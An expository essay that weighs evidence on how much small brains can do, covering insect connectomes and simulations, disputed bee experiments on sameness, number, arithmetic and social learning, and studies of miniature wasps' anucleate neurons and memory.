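John White and colleagues published the first wiring diagram of a whole nervous system in 1986, for the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Michael Winding and colleagues mapped the brain of a fruit fly larva in 2023, and Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues mapped the brain of an adult female fruit fly in 2024.

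| Animal | Neurons | Chemical synapses | Synapses per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (whole nervous system) | 302 | About 5,000 between neurons | About 17 |
| Fruit fly larva (brain) | 3,016 | 548,000 | About 180 |
| Adult fruit fly (brain) | 139,255 | About 50 million | About 360 |

The adult fly has about 46 times as many neurons as the larva but 91 times as many synapses, so neuron counts alone understate the difference between the two networks. People have far more synapses per neuron than flies do. A 2001 estimate from five young men's brains put the number of synapses in the neocortex at 164 trillion, or roughly 10,000 per neuron. These ratios are approximate because teams differ in what they count as one synapse.

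Counting synapses also gives each one equal weight, although one synapse may have many times the effect of another, and a synapse's strength can change as the animal learns. Electron microscope images give clues to strength, such as the size of the contact, but do not measure it. They also only partly reveal the chemicals that neurons release into the surrounding fluid. These chemicals can change how distant cells respond without any synapse between them. In the small ganglion that controls a crab's stomach, they make the same neurons produce different rhythms. A map of synapses also does not record neural activity, so a hungry fly and a well-fed one could have nearly identical maps.

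In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* one at a time and recorded how other neurons responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring map predicted, partly because some chemical signals travel outside the synapses. Biologists had known the worm's wiring for nearly 40 years by then, but could not predict its behaviour from the map alone.

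Simulations of the fly have been more successful with particular behaviours. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used the adult map to build a model of the brain. Each model neuron adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, and the strength of each connection is proportional to its number of synapses. The neurons have no active dendrites. When the researchers activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. Experiments on real flies confirmed predictions about which neurons can trigger feeding. The model also worked for the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae.

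For these reflexes, the pattern of connections matters greatly, while the details of dendrites may make little difference. But the simulated neurons do not fire until someone stimulates them, and the model has no hunger, chemical modulation or learning. Its success with feeding and grooming is weak evidence that it would reproduce behaviour that depends on those things.

In 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues simulated the fly's visual system. They kept the mapped wiring of 64 types of neuron fixed and trained the unknown properties of the cells and synapses until the network could detect motion. The activity of the simulated neurons then agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. The wiring map greatly narrowed the possibilities, but the team also had to know that the circuit's function was to detect motion.

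A lifelike simulated body can make a brain model look more complete than it is. In 2025 Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues published a physical simulation of a fly that walks and flies realistically, but they controlled it with trained artificial networks, not the fly's wiring. The 2024 map covers only the brain, and most of the circuits that move the legs are in the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Anyone who attaches Shiu's model to a simulated body must therefore add something to turn the brain's signals into steps. If the added part was trained to walk, a convincing gait is not evidence that the brain model is correct.

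## What bees can do with under a million neurons

Most of the evidence that a small brain can learn a rule and apply it to something new comes from bees. This is harder than a reflex, such as a fly extending its mouthparts towards sugar. Bees are convenient to test because a forager that finds sugar water in an experiment flies home to unload it and comes back for more, so an investigator can mark her with a dot of paint and give her dozens of trials. Witthöft counted about 850,000 cells in a worker honeybee's brain, nearly all of them neurons. A person has roughly 100,000 times as many neurons.

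Since 2001, researchers have reported that bees can match, count, add, and learn new techniques from one another. Nearly every report has prompted a simpler explanation of the kind Morgan's canon favours, often from bee researchers.

### Matching colours, patterns and smells

In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues tested whether honeybees could learn to choose whichever option matched something they had just seen. *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* (Giurfa, 2021) describes the method. A bee flew into a Y-shaped maze and passed a sample at the entrance, such as a blue disc. The two arms of the maze then showed a blue disc and a yellow one, with sugar water behind the match. The sample changed during training and the reward switched sides at random, so a bee could not succeed by always choosing blue or always turning left.

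After 60 trials with colours, the team replaced the discs with black-and-white gratings, which the bees had not seen in the experiment. The bees chose whichever grating, vertical or horizontal, matched the one at the entrance. Bees trained on gratings likewise chose the matching colour, and bees also transferred the rule between smells and colours. Other bees learned the opposite rule, to choose the option that differed from the sample. According to *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, nobody had shown transfer of a matching rule between senses even in non-human primates.

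One objection was that foraging bees tend to keep to one species of flower, so they might have chosen the matching option out of habit. Giurfa replies that this habit depends on finding food at the first flower, and the sample at the entrance gave none. The habit also cannot explain how bees learned to choose the option that differed. His reply is convincing about the habit, but bees might still have been reacting to how familiar an option seemed from the sample, which they remember for only about five seconds.

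In *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network* (2018), Alex Cope and colleagues showed how bees could learn sameness and difference from a sense of familiarity alone. Their computer model follows the wiring of the mushroom bodies, whose main neurons are called Kenyon cells. In the model, these cells respond more weakly to something the bee has just met, so the matching option produces less total activity than the other one. The network learns sameness by connecting weak activity with sugar and difference by connecting strong activity with sugar, without any part of it representing a relation between two things.

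Giurfa reports that the model reproduced the bees' performance on both rules, and considers it a clue to how a small circuit can support a concept. A sceptic could say instead that the model follows the rules without having the concept. The model can't show that real bees use familiarity, but it weakens the transfer tests as evidence of a concept. Any colour, grating or smell would produce a weaker response the second time, so familiarity would transfer to new stimuli just as a concept would.

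Bees' earlier experience also makes these results harder to interpret. Experimenters usually train older foragers, which have already spent time navigating and visiting flowers. Giurfa points out that the bees chose at random early in training, so they didn't already know the rule, though earlier experience could have helped them learn it. The same doubt applies to a 2025 study, *Relational similarity in wild bumblebees*, which reports that wild bumblebees used relations between objects flexibly across different spatial arrangements, in contrast to earlier findings in great apes. It would be remarkable if bees outdid apes at this, but the experimenters could not control what the bees had learned beforehand.

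Giurfa himself rejects an earlier experiment on sameness in bumblebees because the experimenters let a whole colony into the arena at once and pooled the choices. Nobody could tell how many bees had learned anything, and the experimenters counted repeated choices by one bee as independent.

### Above and below

Honeybees also seem able to learn the relations "above" and "below". In a typical task, each display has a reference shape with a second shape above or below it, and the second shape changes from trial to trial. A bee might find sugar only at displays where the second shape is above the reference shape. If she still chooses correctly when the second shape is new, she seems to have learned the relation.

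In 2018, Marie Guiraud, Mark Roper and Lars Chittka used high-speed cameras to film honeybees doing a task of this kind. The bees approached the displays with stereotyped movements and inspected the shapes one after another, usually beginning with the lower one. A bee that starts with the lower shape needs only to recognise whether it is the reference, because if it is, the other shape must be above it. She can therefore score as well by telling two patterns apart as by judging their spatial relation.

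Investigators can miss a shortcut if they record only right and wrong choices. *Bumblebees Use Sequential Scanning of Countable Items in Visual Patterns* points out that few studies of number have examined how animals inspect the patterns. In *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021) describe an example from their own earlier work. Their bees seemed to have learned to choose shapes by relative size, and they passed an unrewarded test. But the order of the bees' choices showed that midway through training they had switched to a simpler strategy of staying with an option after a reward and leaving it after a failure.

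### Zero and the length of an edge

Some of the most disputed claims about bees concern number. In an early experiment, which Giurfa also reviews, honeybees saw two or three shapes at the entrance to a maze and then had to choose the display inside that had the same number. They succeeded even when the shapes, colours and arrangement changed, but often failed when the entrance display had four or more shapes.

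In *Numerical ordering of zero in honey bees* (2018), Scarlett Howard and colleagues trained bees to choose either the display with more shapes or the one with fewer, using displays of one to six shapes. Bees trained to choose fewer then tended to pick a blank display over a single shape, as though they placed zero below one. Howard told Science News, in *Bees join an exclusive crew of animals*, that even small children struggle to recognise "nothing" as less than one.

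Howard's team kept the total black area the same in every display so that bees could not choose the darker one, but this made other quantities, such as total edge length, vary with the number of shapes. If *n* equal squares share a total area *A*, each has sides of √(*A*/*n*), and their edges add up to 4√(*nA*). Four squares have twice as much edge as one square with the same total area. A blank display has no edge, so a bee that had learned to choose less edge would also rank zero below one.

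MaBouDi and colleagues trained 20 honeybees on displays from the 2018 experiment, half of them to choose more shapes and half to choose fewer. Each bee trained until she chose correctly at least eight times in ten, which took about 41 choices on average. The team then gave each bee three kinds of test. The non-numerical cues in the table are edge length, spatial frequency (how finely dark and light alternate) and convex hull (the smallest area without dents that contains all the shapes).

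| Test | How the displays differed | Choices that fitted the trained number rule | Choices that fitted the non-numerical cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning test | More shapes, usually with higher non-numerical cues | 71% | Not separated from number |
| Equal numbers | Two shapes in every display, but some displays higher on the other cues | Rule gives no answer | 68% |
| Opposed cues | Three shapes, against two shapes higher on the other cues | 37% | 63% |

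The bees passed the learning test but followed the other cues when these conflicted with number. Separate experimenters ran the experiment in Finland and China, and the results did not differ by country. The bees learned the task, as in the original study, but the experiment did not support that study's interpretation that they had learned it by number.

MaBouDi's team also built a model with seven sensory neurons, one decision neuron and one that signalled reward. It reproduced several of Howard's results, including the ranking of zero, using only spatial frequency. But nine neurons is misleadingly few, because the experimenters calculated each image's spatial frequency and supplied it to the model. A bee has to extract it with her eyes and optic lobes, which contain more than 400,000 cells.

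In 2026 Howard, Giurfa and others replied to such criticism. Zanon, Vallortigara and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stimuli that fit* that earlier analyses left out the low spatial frequencies that bees' vision depends on. When they included these frequencies, their results suggested that bees were responding to number rather than spatial frequency. Monash University announced in *Bees pass the maths test* that "the verdict is in".

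That is too confident. The recalculation is a good objection to the nine-neuron model, which relies on spatial frequency varying with number. But MaBouDi's team also tested other cues against number, and recalculating spatial frequency does not change which displays the bees chose. Bees trained to choose more shapes still preferred two shapes to three when the two had longer edges.

Despite this result, bees may be able to use number but prefer an easier cue when one is available, and MaBouDi and colleagues don't claim otherwise. The same team gave bumblebees a stricter test, in which ten displays at once separated number from edge length, area and the other visual cues. The bumblebees' choices followed number, but the team warns that the bees might have judged how long it took to scan each display, which also increases with the number of shapes.

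The interpretation of *An insect brain organizes numbers on a left-to-right mental number line* (2022) depends on the same issue. Bees trained on one number saw two identical displays of a new number, one on the left and one on the right. Their preference for the left or right display depended on the number they had trained with. Because the displays were identical, the bees could not have used differences in edge or pattern to choose between them. But this design does not show which quantity the bees compared with the one they remembered. The paper also cites evidence that bees link larger numbers with larger sizes, which suggests that they have a general sense of more and less, and number may be only part of it.

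### Counting with four neurons

Vasas and Chittka (2018) asked how large a circuit must be to count. They gave a network of four artificial neurons the visual input that a bee receives as she flies from one item to the next, and the network reliably estimated the number of items.

Scanning shapes one after another makes counting them much easier. To count the shapes in a photograph all at once, a network has to separate each shape from the background and from its neighbours. A bee that scans close to the display sees a dark patch, then a light gap, then another dark patch. A circuit that responds to each change and keeps a running total could count the shapes without recognising them. Vasas and Chittka therefore suggest that the bees' solution may be elegant because of how they fly, and not because they use concepts such as "more" or "zero".

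The four-neuron network keeps a running count, unlike a bee that judges displays by edge length. But it can do so only because the bee's flight has already arranged the input. Four neurons would not be enough to control the flight or see the patterns, so the result shows how little a brain must add to do this task, not how small a working brain could be.

### Adding and subtracting one

Howard, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Numerical cognition in honeybees enables addition and subtraction*, reported that honeybees could do simple arithmetic. Their companion paper, *Achieving arithmetic learning in honeybees and examining how individuals learn* (2019), describes the training. A bee saw between one and five shapes at the entrance to a Y-maze, then had to choose the display with one more shape if they were blue, or one fewer if they were yellow. She got sugar water for a correct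 choice and bitter quinine solution for a wrong one. Over 100 trials, the 14 bees improved from chance to an average of 80% correct.

The team's controls ruled out several simpler rules. A bee could not succeed consistently by choosing the display most like the sample, because the wrong display sometimes had the same number of shapes as the sample. She also could not succeed consistently by choosing the smaller number on yellow trials. After three yellow shapes, for example, the options might be two and one, and only two was correct. The tests also used new shapes and a new sample number.

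The average of 80% does not show that the bees were adding or subtracting exactly one. Suppose that a bee seeing yellow chose any number smaller than the sample, and guessed if both options were smaller. With a sample of two, she would always be right, because the correct answer, one, would be the only smaller option. With a sample of five, the correct answer is four, so she would have to guess whenever the wrong answer was one, two or three. If all wrong answers from one to five were equally common, her success rates for samples of two, three, four and five would be 100%, 87.5%, 75% and 62.5%, an average of 81%. The matching rule for blue gives the same average. Real bees make mistakes whatever rule they use, so they would probably have scored somewhat lower with this one. Still, the best evidence that bees add or subtract exactly one comes from trials in which both options are larger than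 the sample or both are smaller.

Individual bees' learning was also less regular than the average suggests. Howard and colleagues had expected each bee to jump from guessing to frequent success once she grasped the rule, but they found no consistent point at which this happened. The objection about edge length also applies here, because the displays had equal areas of colour and an extra shape would usually have increased the total edge length. A recent interview about this research, in Apimondia's *Honey Bees Math Skills* (2026), uses the more cautious term "counting-like abilities".

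### Strings, balls and puzzle boxes

Bumblebees can also learn to move objects, and seem to learn much faster after watching another bee. In *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling*, Alem, Perry and colleagues (2016) placed a reward where a bee could reach it only by pulling a string. Very few bees solved the problem by themselves, but most learned when the team trained them in steps.

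Alem and colleagues had other bees watch from a transparent cage while a trained bee pulled strings, twice on each of five foraging trips. Each observer then had five minutes to try it. Of the 25 observers, 15 succeeded, compared with 2 of 25 untrained bees that had not watched. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but observers need not have understood how a string works. The team explains the learning by associations. An observer may have learned that the place where another bee stood was worth visiting, then discovered by trial and error that tugging the string brought the reward closer.

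Loukola, Perry and colleagues (2017), in *Data from: Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior*, tested whether bees do more than copy. Bees had to move a ball to a target to get sugar. Some first watched a live or model bee do it, some saw the ball move by means of a hidden magnet, and some saw no demonstration. Those that watched a live or model bee learned best. The demonstrators always moved the farthest of several balls, but the observers tended to move the nearest, even when it was black and the demonstrator's had been yellow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Even bumblebees can learn to use tools, scientists show* (2017).

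Bees that took the nearest ball saved effort and were not exactly copying what they had seen. But a bee might learn only that a ball at the target brings sugar, then move the first ball she meets. She would seem to have improved the technique without comparing two plans. The movement may not be entirely new either. Dave Goulson, a bumblebee researcher quoted in Science News' *Score! Bumblebees see how to sink ball in goal*, points out that bumblebees drag nest material backwards in a similar way. This habit may also explain why observer bees pulled the ball backwards after watching a model bee push it forwards.

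In all these tasks, a few bees succeeded without a demonstrator, so watching may only have sped up a discovery they could have made alone. Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues (2023), in *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning*, gave bees a box they could open in two ways. Observers learned the demonstrator's method and still preferred it after discovering the other. Some bees in colonies without a demonstrator also opened the box, though less proficiently.

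Alice Bridges and colleagues therefore designed a harder box for *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024). A bee had to push one tab aside before she could push a second to reach the sugar, and she got no reward for the first step. No bee solved it without training or a demonstrator. The experimenters could train demonstrators only by temporarily adding a reward for the first step. About a third of the bees that observed those demonstrators learned both steps without ever receiving the extra reward.

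This is better evidence of social learning than the earlier tasks, because animals rarely learn to perform an unrewarded step by trial and error. The title's "too complex to innovate alone" goes further than the result, since a limited number of bees failed in a limited time, and one bee in ten thousand might succeed. The observer bees also didn't need to understand how the box worked. They could have reproduced the sequence one step at a time if each tab became attractive because another bee had been there.

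### The ball beneath the flower

In a study published in *Science* in June 2026, Akshaye Bhambore, Olli Loukola and colleagues claim that bumblebees can solve a problem without any demonstration. They adapted the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler's experiment in which chimpanzees stacked boxes to reach a banana. *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment* (Prisco, 2026) describes their version. Bees first learned that a blue artificial flower held sugar, with a foam ball nearby. Next, they pushed the ball off the flower to feed. Finally, the team moved the flower to the ceiling, above one of four pits that could hold the ball. The bees could not reach the flower from the floor, and the ceiling was too low for them to fly up to it. Of the bees that had been through the first two stages, 75% rolled the ball beneath the flower and climbed on it.

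James Nieh, a bee biologist who was not involved, told Prisco that bumblebees do not naturally move objects to make platforms. The full solution was therefore new to them, but in the second stage they had already moved the ball near a blue flower and received sugar. Bumblebees also like rolling balls, and Loukola acknowledges in NPR's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps* (2026) that a bee might have solved the problem by accident while playing with the ball. Bhambore says that the bees succeeded without trial and error, but Loukola says that some took longer and made more errors before continuing.

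The team ran further experiments to test whether the bees had succeeded by accident. Refractor's *Bumblebees can solve problems like big-brained vertebrates* reports that when the flower was out of sight, 16 of 22 bees rolled the ball through an opening and reached the flower. In another, the team showed bees a flower above one of two compartments, then hid it. The trial ended when a bee rolled the ball into either compartment, and 23 of 30 bees chose the correct one. If each bee had guessed, at least 23 would be right only about once in 380 such experiments. This is good evidence that the bees remembered where the flower had been.

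However, they may not have planned the route. Refractor also reports that 16 of the 23 successful bees went straight to the correct side, so the other seven tried the wrong side first. If all seven unsuccessful bees also started towards the wrong side, the first attempts divided 16 to 14, about what guessing would produce. The evidence would then come mainly from the bees that turned back before the ball dropped. They may have remembered the flower's position and corrected themselves, or noticed something on the way that showed they were wrong. Films of the turning points could help decide between these explanations.

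### What a shortcut shows about the capacity

One could conclude that a bee that uses a shortcut lacks the capacity the task seemed to test. This is reasonable for a bee that solves the above-and-below task by checking the bottom shape first. If an experimenter made her approach the displays from the top, she would meet the upper shape first. A bee that understood "above" would still choose correctly, but one that kept choosing the display where the first shape was the reference would now pick the one with the other shape below it.

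The opposite conclusion is that the capacity is real but requires less neural processing than people thought. A child who counts marbles by touching each in turn is also using movement to simplify the problem, and we still say that she can count. An animal that uses other cues may still have a sense of number. MaBouDi and colleagues cite an experiment in which human adults, who could certainly count, compared numbers of dots, and irrelevant cues explained half of the variation in their performance.

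Which conclusion is right depends on how many kinds of problem the shortcut can solve. Edge length is a different quantity from number, so a bee that relies on it chooses wrongly when the two conflict. Tallying items one at a time is much closer to what people mean by counting, even if it only works for small numbers. The model of sameness is harder to classify, because a bee can use familiarity to pick the match from almost any two stimuli, but only if it hasn't recently seen the wrong option too.

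New shapes and colours are therefore not always enough to test transfer. The new task must also lead a bee using the shortcut to choose differently from a bee with the capacity. For sameness, an experimenter could show two samples one after the other and reward the bee for choosing the option that matches the first. Both options would then be familiar, but the one matching the second sample would usually be more familiar. A bee relying on familiarity alone would tend to choose wrongly, while one that could compare an option with a particular sample might learn the task. She would also need to remember the order of the samples, so failure would be less informative than success.

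MaBouDi and colleagues recommend testing whether animals can transfer number from one sense to another. In one experiment they cite, monkeys matched the combined number of shapes and tones in a sequence to a display with the same number of squares. Sounds have no edge length, so edges could not have guided the match. An intermediate step for bees would be to train them on a number of flashes and test them with a number of shapes. *Duration discrimination in the bumblebee Bombus terrestris* (2025) shows that bumblebees can tell long flashes from short ones, so the experimenter would have to vary the length of the flashes to prevent bees from using total time instead of number. If bees passed, a sceptic could still credit a small circuit that adds one for each event, whether flash or shape, but a circuit that did this reliably would be counting.

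Such a result would be evidence against the view that counting requires a large brain, but it would not show that a bee's mental capacity equals a monkey's. A four-neuron network does one job on input already prepared for it, and each of these experiments tests one skill after careful training. The experiments reveal little about how many skills a bee can learn, how long she retains them, or how well she can combine them, and additional neurons may matter most for these abilities.

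## What extra neurons add, and how small a brain can be

If bees can do so much with so few neurons, it is unclear what larger brains are for. Lars Chittka, who ran many of the bee experiments, and Jeremy Niven of the University of Cambridge took up this question in *Are bigger brains better?* (2009). They argue that extra neurons mostly let an animal do the same kinds of thing better:

1. Many insects have varied movements, elaborate societies and some cognition, although their brains are very small.
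2. In computer models, small networks can judge number, direct attention and sort things into rough categories, as insects do.
3. Large animals need large neurons, which accounts for part of the size of their brains.
4. Large brains also contain more copies of the same circuits. These add precision, detail, storage and parallel processing, which is handling several things at once.
5. Such gains are unlikely to produce the new kinds of behaviour that people expect from larger brains. How a brain divides into parts, and how those parts connect, may matter more.

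*Bigger not necessarily better, when it comes to brains* (2009), a press release from Queen Mary, University of London, quotes Chittka, a professor there, comparing bigger brains to "bigger hard drives, not necessarily better processors" and saying that brain size doesn't predict an animal's capacity for intelligent behaviour. The second claim is too strong, since absolute brain size predicts how primates perform on many tests. The paper claims only that the relation is weaker than people assume.

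### Adding up small circuits

The bee experiments support the claim that insects have some cognition, though a shortcut can explain many of the results. The computer models are harder to interpret because each one performs a single task. According to the press release, a few hundred nerve cells could be enough for counting, and Vasas and Chittka later built a model that counts with four.

Small circuits can still add up to a large brain. If counting takes 300 neurons and an insect has 1,000 skills that each need a separate circuit of that size, it needs 300,000 neurons, nearly as many as Witthöft found in a bee's mushroom bodies. Real brains save neurons by using the same ones for several purposes. *The Art of Being Small* (van der Woude, 2017), a thesis on tiny wasps, gives the example of VUMmx1, a single honeybee neuron that takes part in several kinds of learning. But two tasks that need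 the same neurons at the same moment can interfere. An animal must also decide which circuit controls its body at each moment, and a model with only one task leaves that out.

### Longer distances and thicker fibres

Large animals need large neurons partly because signals have further to travel. At one metre per second, a signal crosses a bee's brain in about a millisecond but would take 140 milliseconds to travel 14 centimetres through a human brain. In an axon without insulation, speed increases only with the square root of the diameter, so to carry a signal ten times faster, the axon must be 100 times as thick, with 10,000 times the cross-sectional area. Vertebrates avoid most of this thickening by wrapping many of their long axons in fatty insulation, which also takes up space.

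This explains why large brains are heavy for their number of neurons, but not why they have so many. Larger muscles need more nerve cells to control them, as the press release says, but outside the cortex and cerebellum an elephant has no more neurons than a person. Most of the difference in neuron count between a bee and a person needs another explanation.

### Noise and averaging

One possible explanation is precision. Neurons are noisy, partly because the channels in their membranes open and close at random. Suppose a patch of membrane has 100 channels, each open a tenth of the time. On average 10 are open, with a standard deviation of 3, so the current fluctuates by about 30%. With 10,000 channels, the average is 1,000 and the standard deviation is 30, so the current fluctuates by only about 3%. Van der Woude explains that small neurons have less membrane, so they have fewer channels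 and are noisier. Their thinner fibres may also fire less often, and they have less room for mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy.

A large brain can reduce noise further by giving many neurons the same job. If *N* neurons each estimate the same quantity, with independent errors whose standard deviation is σ, the variances add. The sum of the estimates then has a standard deviation of σ√*N*, and their average has a standard deviation of σ/√*N*. A hundred neurons are therefore ten times as precise as one, but a hundredfold improvement takes 10,000. If a person used all their extra neurons to copy a bee's circuits 100,000 times, the averaged estimates would be only about 316 times as precise as the bee's.

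The real gain is probably smaller, because neurons with the same inputs tend to make the same errors. If they share a fraction ρ of the variance, the error of the average is σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*). When ρ is 0.1, a hundred neurons reduce the error to 0.33σ, and adding more cannot reduce it below about 0.32σ. This is a reason to doubt that a large brain uses most of its neurons for averaging. A small animal can also average over time by looking again, if it has time.

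Precision also takes energy. If every neuron uses the same amount, halving the error takes four times the energy. The University of Cambridge's *Think small* describes how Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated the energy that light-sensitive cells in various insects use for each bit of information. They found energy use rose faster than performance. Natural selection should therefore favour extra neurons only when the added precision is worth the extra food they require.

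### Room for memories

Storage grows more nearly in proportion to size. Animals learn largely by changing the strengths of synapses, and a new memory can overwrite an old one. If each new memory resets a random 1% of an animal's modifiable synapses, 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the synapses that held the first memory are still intact after 100 more memories, and fewer than 1% are after 500. If a memory always takes the same number of synapses, a brain with ten times as many modifiable synapses would reset only 0.1% each time. It could form about 1,000 more memories before only 37% of the first memory's synapses were intact. Brains may retain memories longer by protecting important synapses from change.

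An animal can make mistakes for reasons other than a lack of memory storage. According to Neuroscience News' *Wasp Mothers Juggle Nests with Memory That Rivals Human Scheduling*, female digger wasps of the genus *Ammophila* remember up to nine nests at once, each with one offspring. They feed the offspring in order of age without rechecking the nests. They sometimes get the order wrong when they have more offspring to choose between, or when a death changes the sequence.

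Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 spots, so a wasp that only had to remember which of about 1,000 possible spots held each of nine nests would need 90 bits. Remembering real landmarks and views takes far more, but the errors were in the order of feeding, so a shortage of synapses isn't the obvious explanation. The wasp may find it harder to keep the order up to date than to remember the places.

### When more of the same does something new

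The weakest step in Chittka and Niven's argument is the inference that more storage and precision give an animal no new kinds of ability. A computer program that needs more memory than the machine has will not run, however good the processor. Similarly, an animal that forgets a sample after five seconds can't match it with something it finds a minute later, even if it has learned the rule. A difference of degree in memory can therefore determine whether an animal can do a task at all.

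More precise senses can also change how an animal behaves. The killer fly, which *Think small* also describes, is about four millimetres long and hunts other insects. Its tiny eyes limit it to prey that flies close by. It takes off before it can tell whether it could catch or subdue its target, then decides whether to continue once it gets nearer. A dragonfly has larger eyes and a larger brain, so it can judge the prey before it attacks, which spares it some dangerous and useless flights. Chittka and Niven could reply that both insects make the same judgement at different times, and that much of the difference is in their eyes.

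What copies of a circuit can do also depends on how they connect. Copies that work side by side on the same input give a more precise version of one answer. Copies connected in series, each working on the output of the last, may compute something that no single copy could, just as simple units need an extra layer to compute exclusive-or. Chittka and Niven allow for this when they say connections may matter more than size. But extra stages require extra neurons, so the two are not really alternatives. Connecting every part to every other also becomes harder as a brain grows, since 10 parts can form 45 pairs and 100 parts can form 4,950. Nobody has a complete wiring map of a human brain, so it is uncertain how much of it consists of side-by-side copies.

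Comparisons of many animals also suggest that the size of some brain parts affects what an animal can do. In a 2015 review of how large brains evolved, Sarah Farris writes that flexible and innovative behaviour, including learning, is common in animals with large higher brain centres, the parts that combine information. Among insects, those with large higher centres may often be able to learn places. This is only a correlation, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that extra neurons merely sharpen what an animal already does.

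### A wasp the size of an amoeba

The smallest insects are the best evidence of how few neurons a complex animal can manage with. Wasps of the genus *Megaphragma* lay their eggs inside the eggs of thrips, which are also tiny insects. In *The smallest insects evolve anucleate neurons*, Polilov (2012) examined a species only 0.2 millimetres long, about the size of some amoebas. Its pupae had about 7,400 cells in the central nervous system, about 4,600 of them in the brain. The three adults he examined had only 339 to 372 cell nuclei there, with 179 to 253 in the brain.

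Shortly before the adult emerges, more than 95% of its neurons lose their cell bodies, including the nuclei, but their branches and axons survive. Reviews sometimes quote a figure of 215 neurons for this wasp, but that is the average number of brain neurons that still have nuclei. Polilov did not count all the adult's neurons directly. He assumed that the adult has as many as the late pupa, because the number hardly changes between those stages in *Trichogramma evanescens*, a related wasp with about 37,000 neurons in its brain.

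Losing the cell bodies saves space. In Polilov's wasps, the brain shrank from 93,600 cubic micrometres in the pupa to 52,200 in the adult. Some tiny beetles make room by moving part of the brain into the thorax, the middle section of the body. *Structure of the Brain of the Smallest Coleoptera* (Makarova and Polilov, 2022) reports that a beetle about as small as *Megaphragma* does this and keeps a large number of nuclei. Wasps can't move part of the brain into the thorax because their necks are narrow and flexible.

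Other tiny wasps also lose nuclei from their brains. Makarova, Veko and Polilov found that a second *Megaphragma* species loses up to 97% of them (*Metamorphosis and denucleation of the brain in the miniature wasp Megaphragma viggianii*, 2022). Desyatirkina reports 8,600 nuclei in that species' pupal brain and an average of 364 in two adults (*Ultrastructural organization of anucleate and nucleate neurons in Megaphragma viggianii*, 2022). The pupal count implies nearly twice as many brain cells as in Polilov's species, so neither species' figure can represent the whole genus. Polilov, Hakimi and Makarova found the same loss in two species from another family and concluded that it evolved at least twice (*Extremely small wasps independently lost the nuclei in the brain neurons*, 2023).

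Adult *Megaphragma* can still fly, feed and search for hosts. The eye of *M. viggianii* has only 29 facets, whereas a honeybee's has thousands. Makarova, Chua and colleagues (2025) counted 478 cells in the wasp's eye, all with nuclei, in *The first complete 3D reconstruction and morphofunctional mapping of an insect eye*. Facets along the upper edge seem specialised for detecting polarised light, as they are in larger insects. This fits Chittka and Niven's view well, since the wasp's eye provides much less detail than a larger insect's but seems to keep the same functions.

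It is less clear how much the wasp loses in other ways. A cell needs its nucleus to make new copies of the genetic instructions for proteins, and in other insects long-term memory depends on making new proteins. *Megaphragma* might therefore be unable to form such memories, but none of these studies tested its learning. Van der Woude suggests that the missing nuclei may also shorten its life, since adults live for about five days at 25°C, compared with 25 days for a species of *Trichogramma*. But Polilov considers their lifespan comparable to that of many larger relatives. Polilov and colleagues think the most important open question is how well the surviving parts of these neurons work.

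Several thousand neurons are enough for the wasp to fly and find a host. Other insects' additional neurons aren't necessarily superfluous, because the smallest insects may live in ways that demand less. *Trichogramma*, for example, has little control over the direction of its flight and rides to egg-laying sites on butterflies.

### Memory in large and small wasps

*Trichogramma* and the larger wasp *Nasonia vitripennis* allow a more direct test of what a larger brain adds. Their adult size depends on how many larvae share the same food, so experimenters can raise genetically identical wasps of very different sizes. *Differential effects of brain size on memory performance in parasitic wasps* (van der Woude, Huigens and Smid, 2018) compared the memories of large and small wasps raised this way. Large *Nasonia* averaged 2.6 millimetres long and small ones 1.7, while large *Trichogramma* averaged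 0.75 and small ones 0.52.

The wasps had one chance to lay eggs near a smell or colour, then encountered a different smell or colour with no hosts to lay eggs in. Later they chose between the two in a tube or T-shaped maze. The score is the percentage of wasps that chose, say, vanilla after training with it, minus the percentage that chose vanilla after training with the other smell. A score of 0 means no memory and 100 means perfect memory. The details are in van der Woude's thesis, for which nearly 10,000 wasps made a choice.

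| Wasp and cue | Time after training | Scores of small wasps | Scores of large wasps |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nasonia*, smell | 1, 3 and 5 days | 24, 23, 16 | 46, 36, 32 |
| *Nasonia*, colour | 1, 4 and 24 hours | 25, 28, 3 | 41, 37, 12 |
| *Trichogramma*, smell | 1, 4 and 24 hours | 21, 18, 9 | 20, 11, 6 |
| *Trichogramma*, colour | 1, 4 and 24 hours | 29, 18, 11 | 31, 21, 7 |

Large *Nasonia* remembered better than small ones. A day after training, about 73% of large wasps chose correctly (a score of 46), compared with about 62% of small ones. Sluggishness in the small wasps can't explain the difference, because they were slightly less likely than large ones to make a choice in the colour tests but more likely in the smell tests.

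In *Trichogramma*, large and small wasps remembered about equally well. Each of the six comparisons has a wide margin of error, but combining them gives a more precise estimate. Small wasps scored 1.7 points higher on average, with a 95% interval from 5 points lower to 8 points higher if the comparisons are treated as independent. Large *Trichogramma* are therefore unlikely to have an advantage as big as the 14 points that large *Nasonia* averaged.

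Differences in brain structure may explain why size mattered in only one species. Small *Nasonia* have relatively small mushroom bodies. Small *Trichogramma* may have smaller neurons than large ones, but just as many. Van der Woude counted the neurons that use serotonin, dopamine or octopamine, three chemical messengers, and found no significant difference in number between small and large wasps. The cell bodies of the serotonin neurons averaged 1.8 micrometres across in small wasps and 2.4 in large ones.

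These were only a few dozen of about 37,000 neurons. If the others follow the same pattern, the large and small *Trichogramma* had brains of different volumes but equal neuron counts. Their equal memories would then be evidence against brain volume as a measure of mental capacity, but would be expected if neuron count is a good measure.

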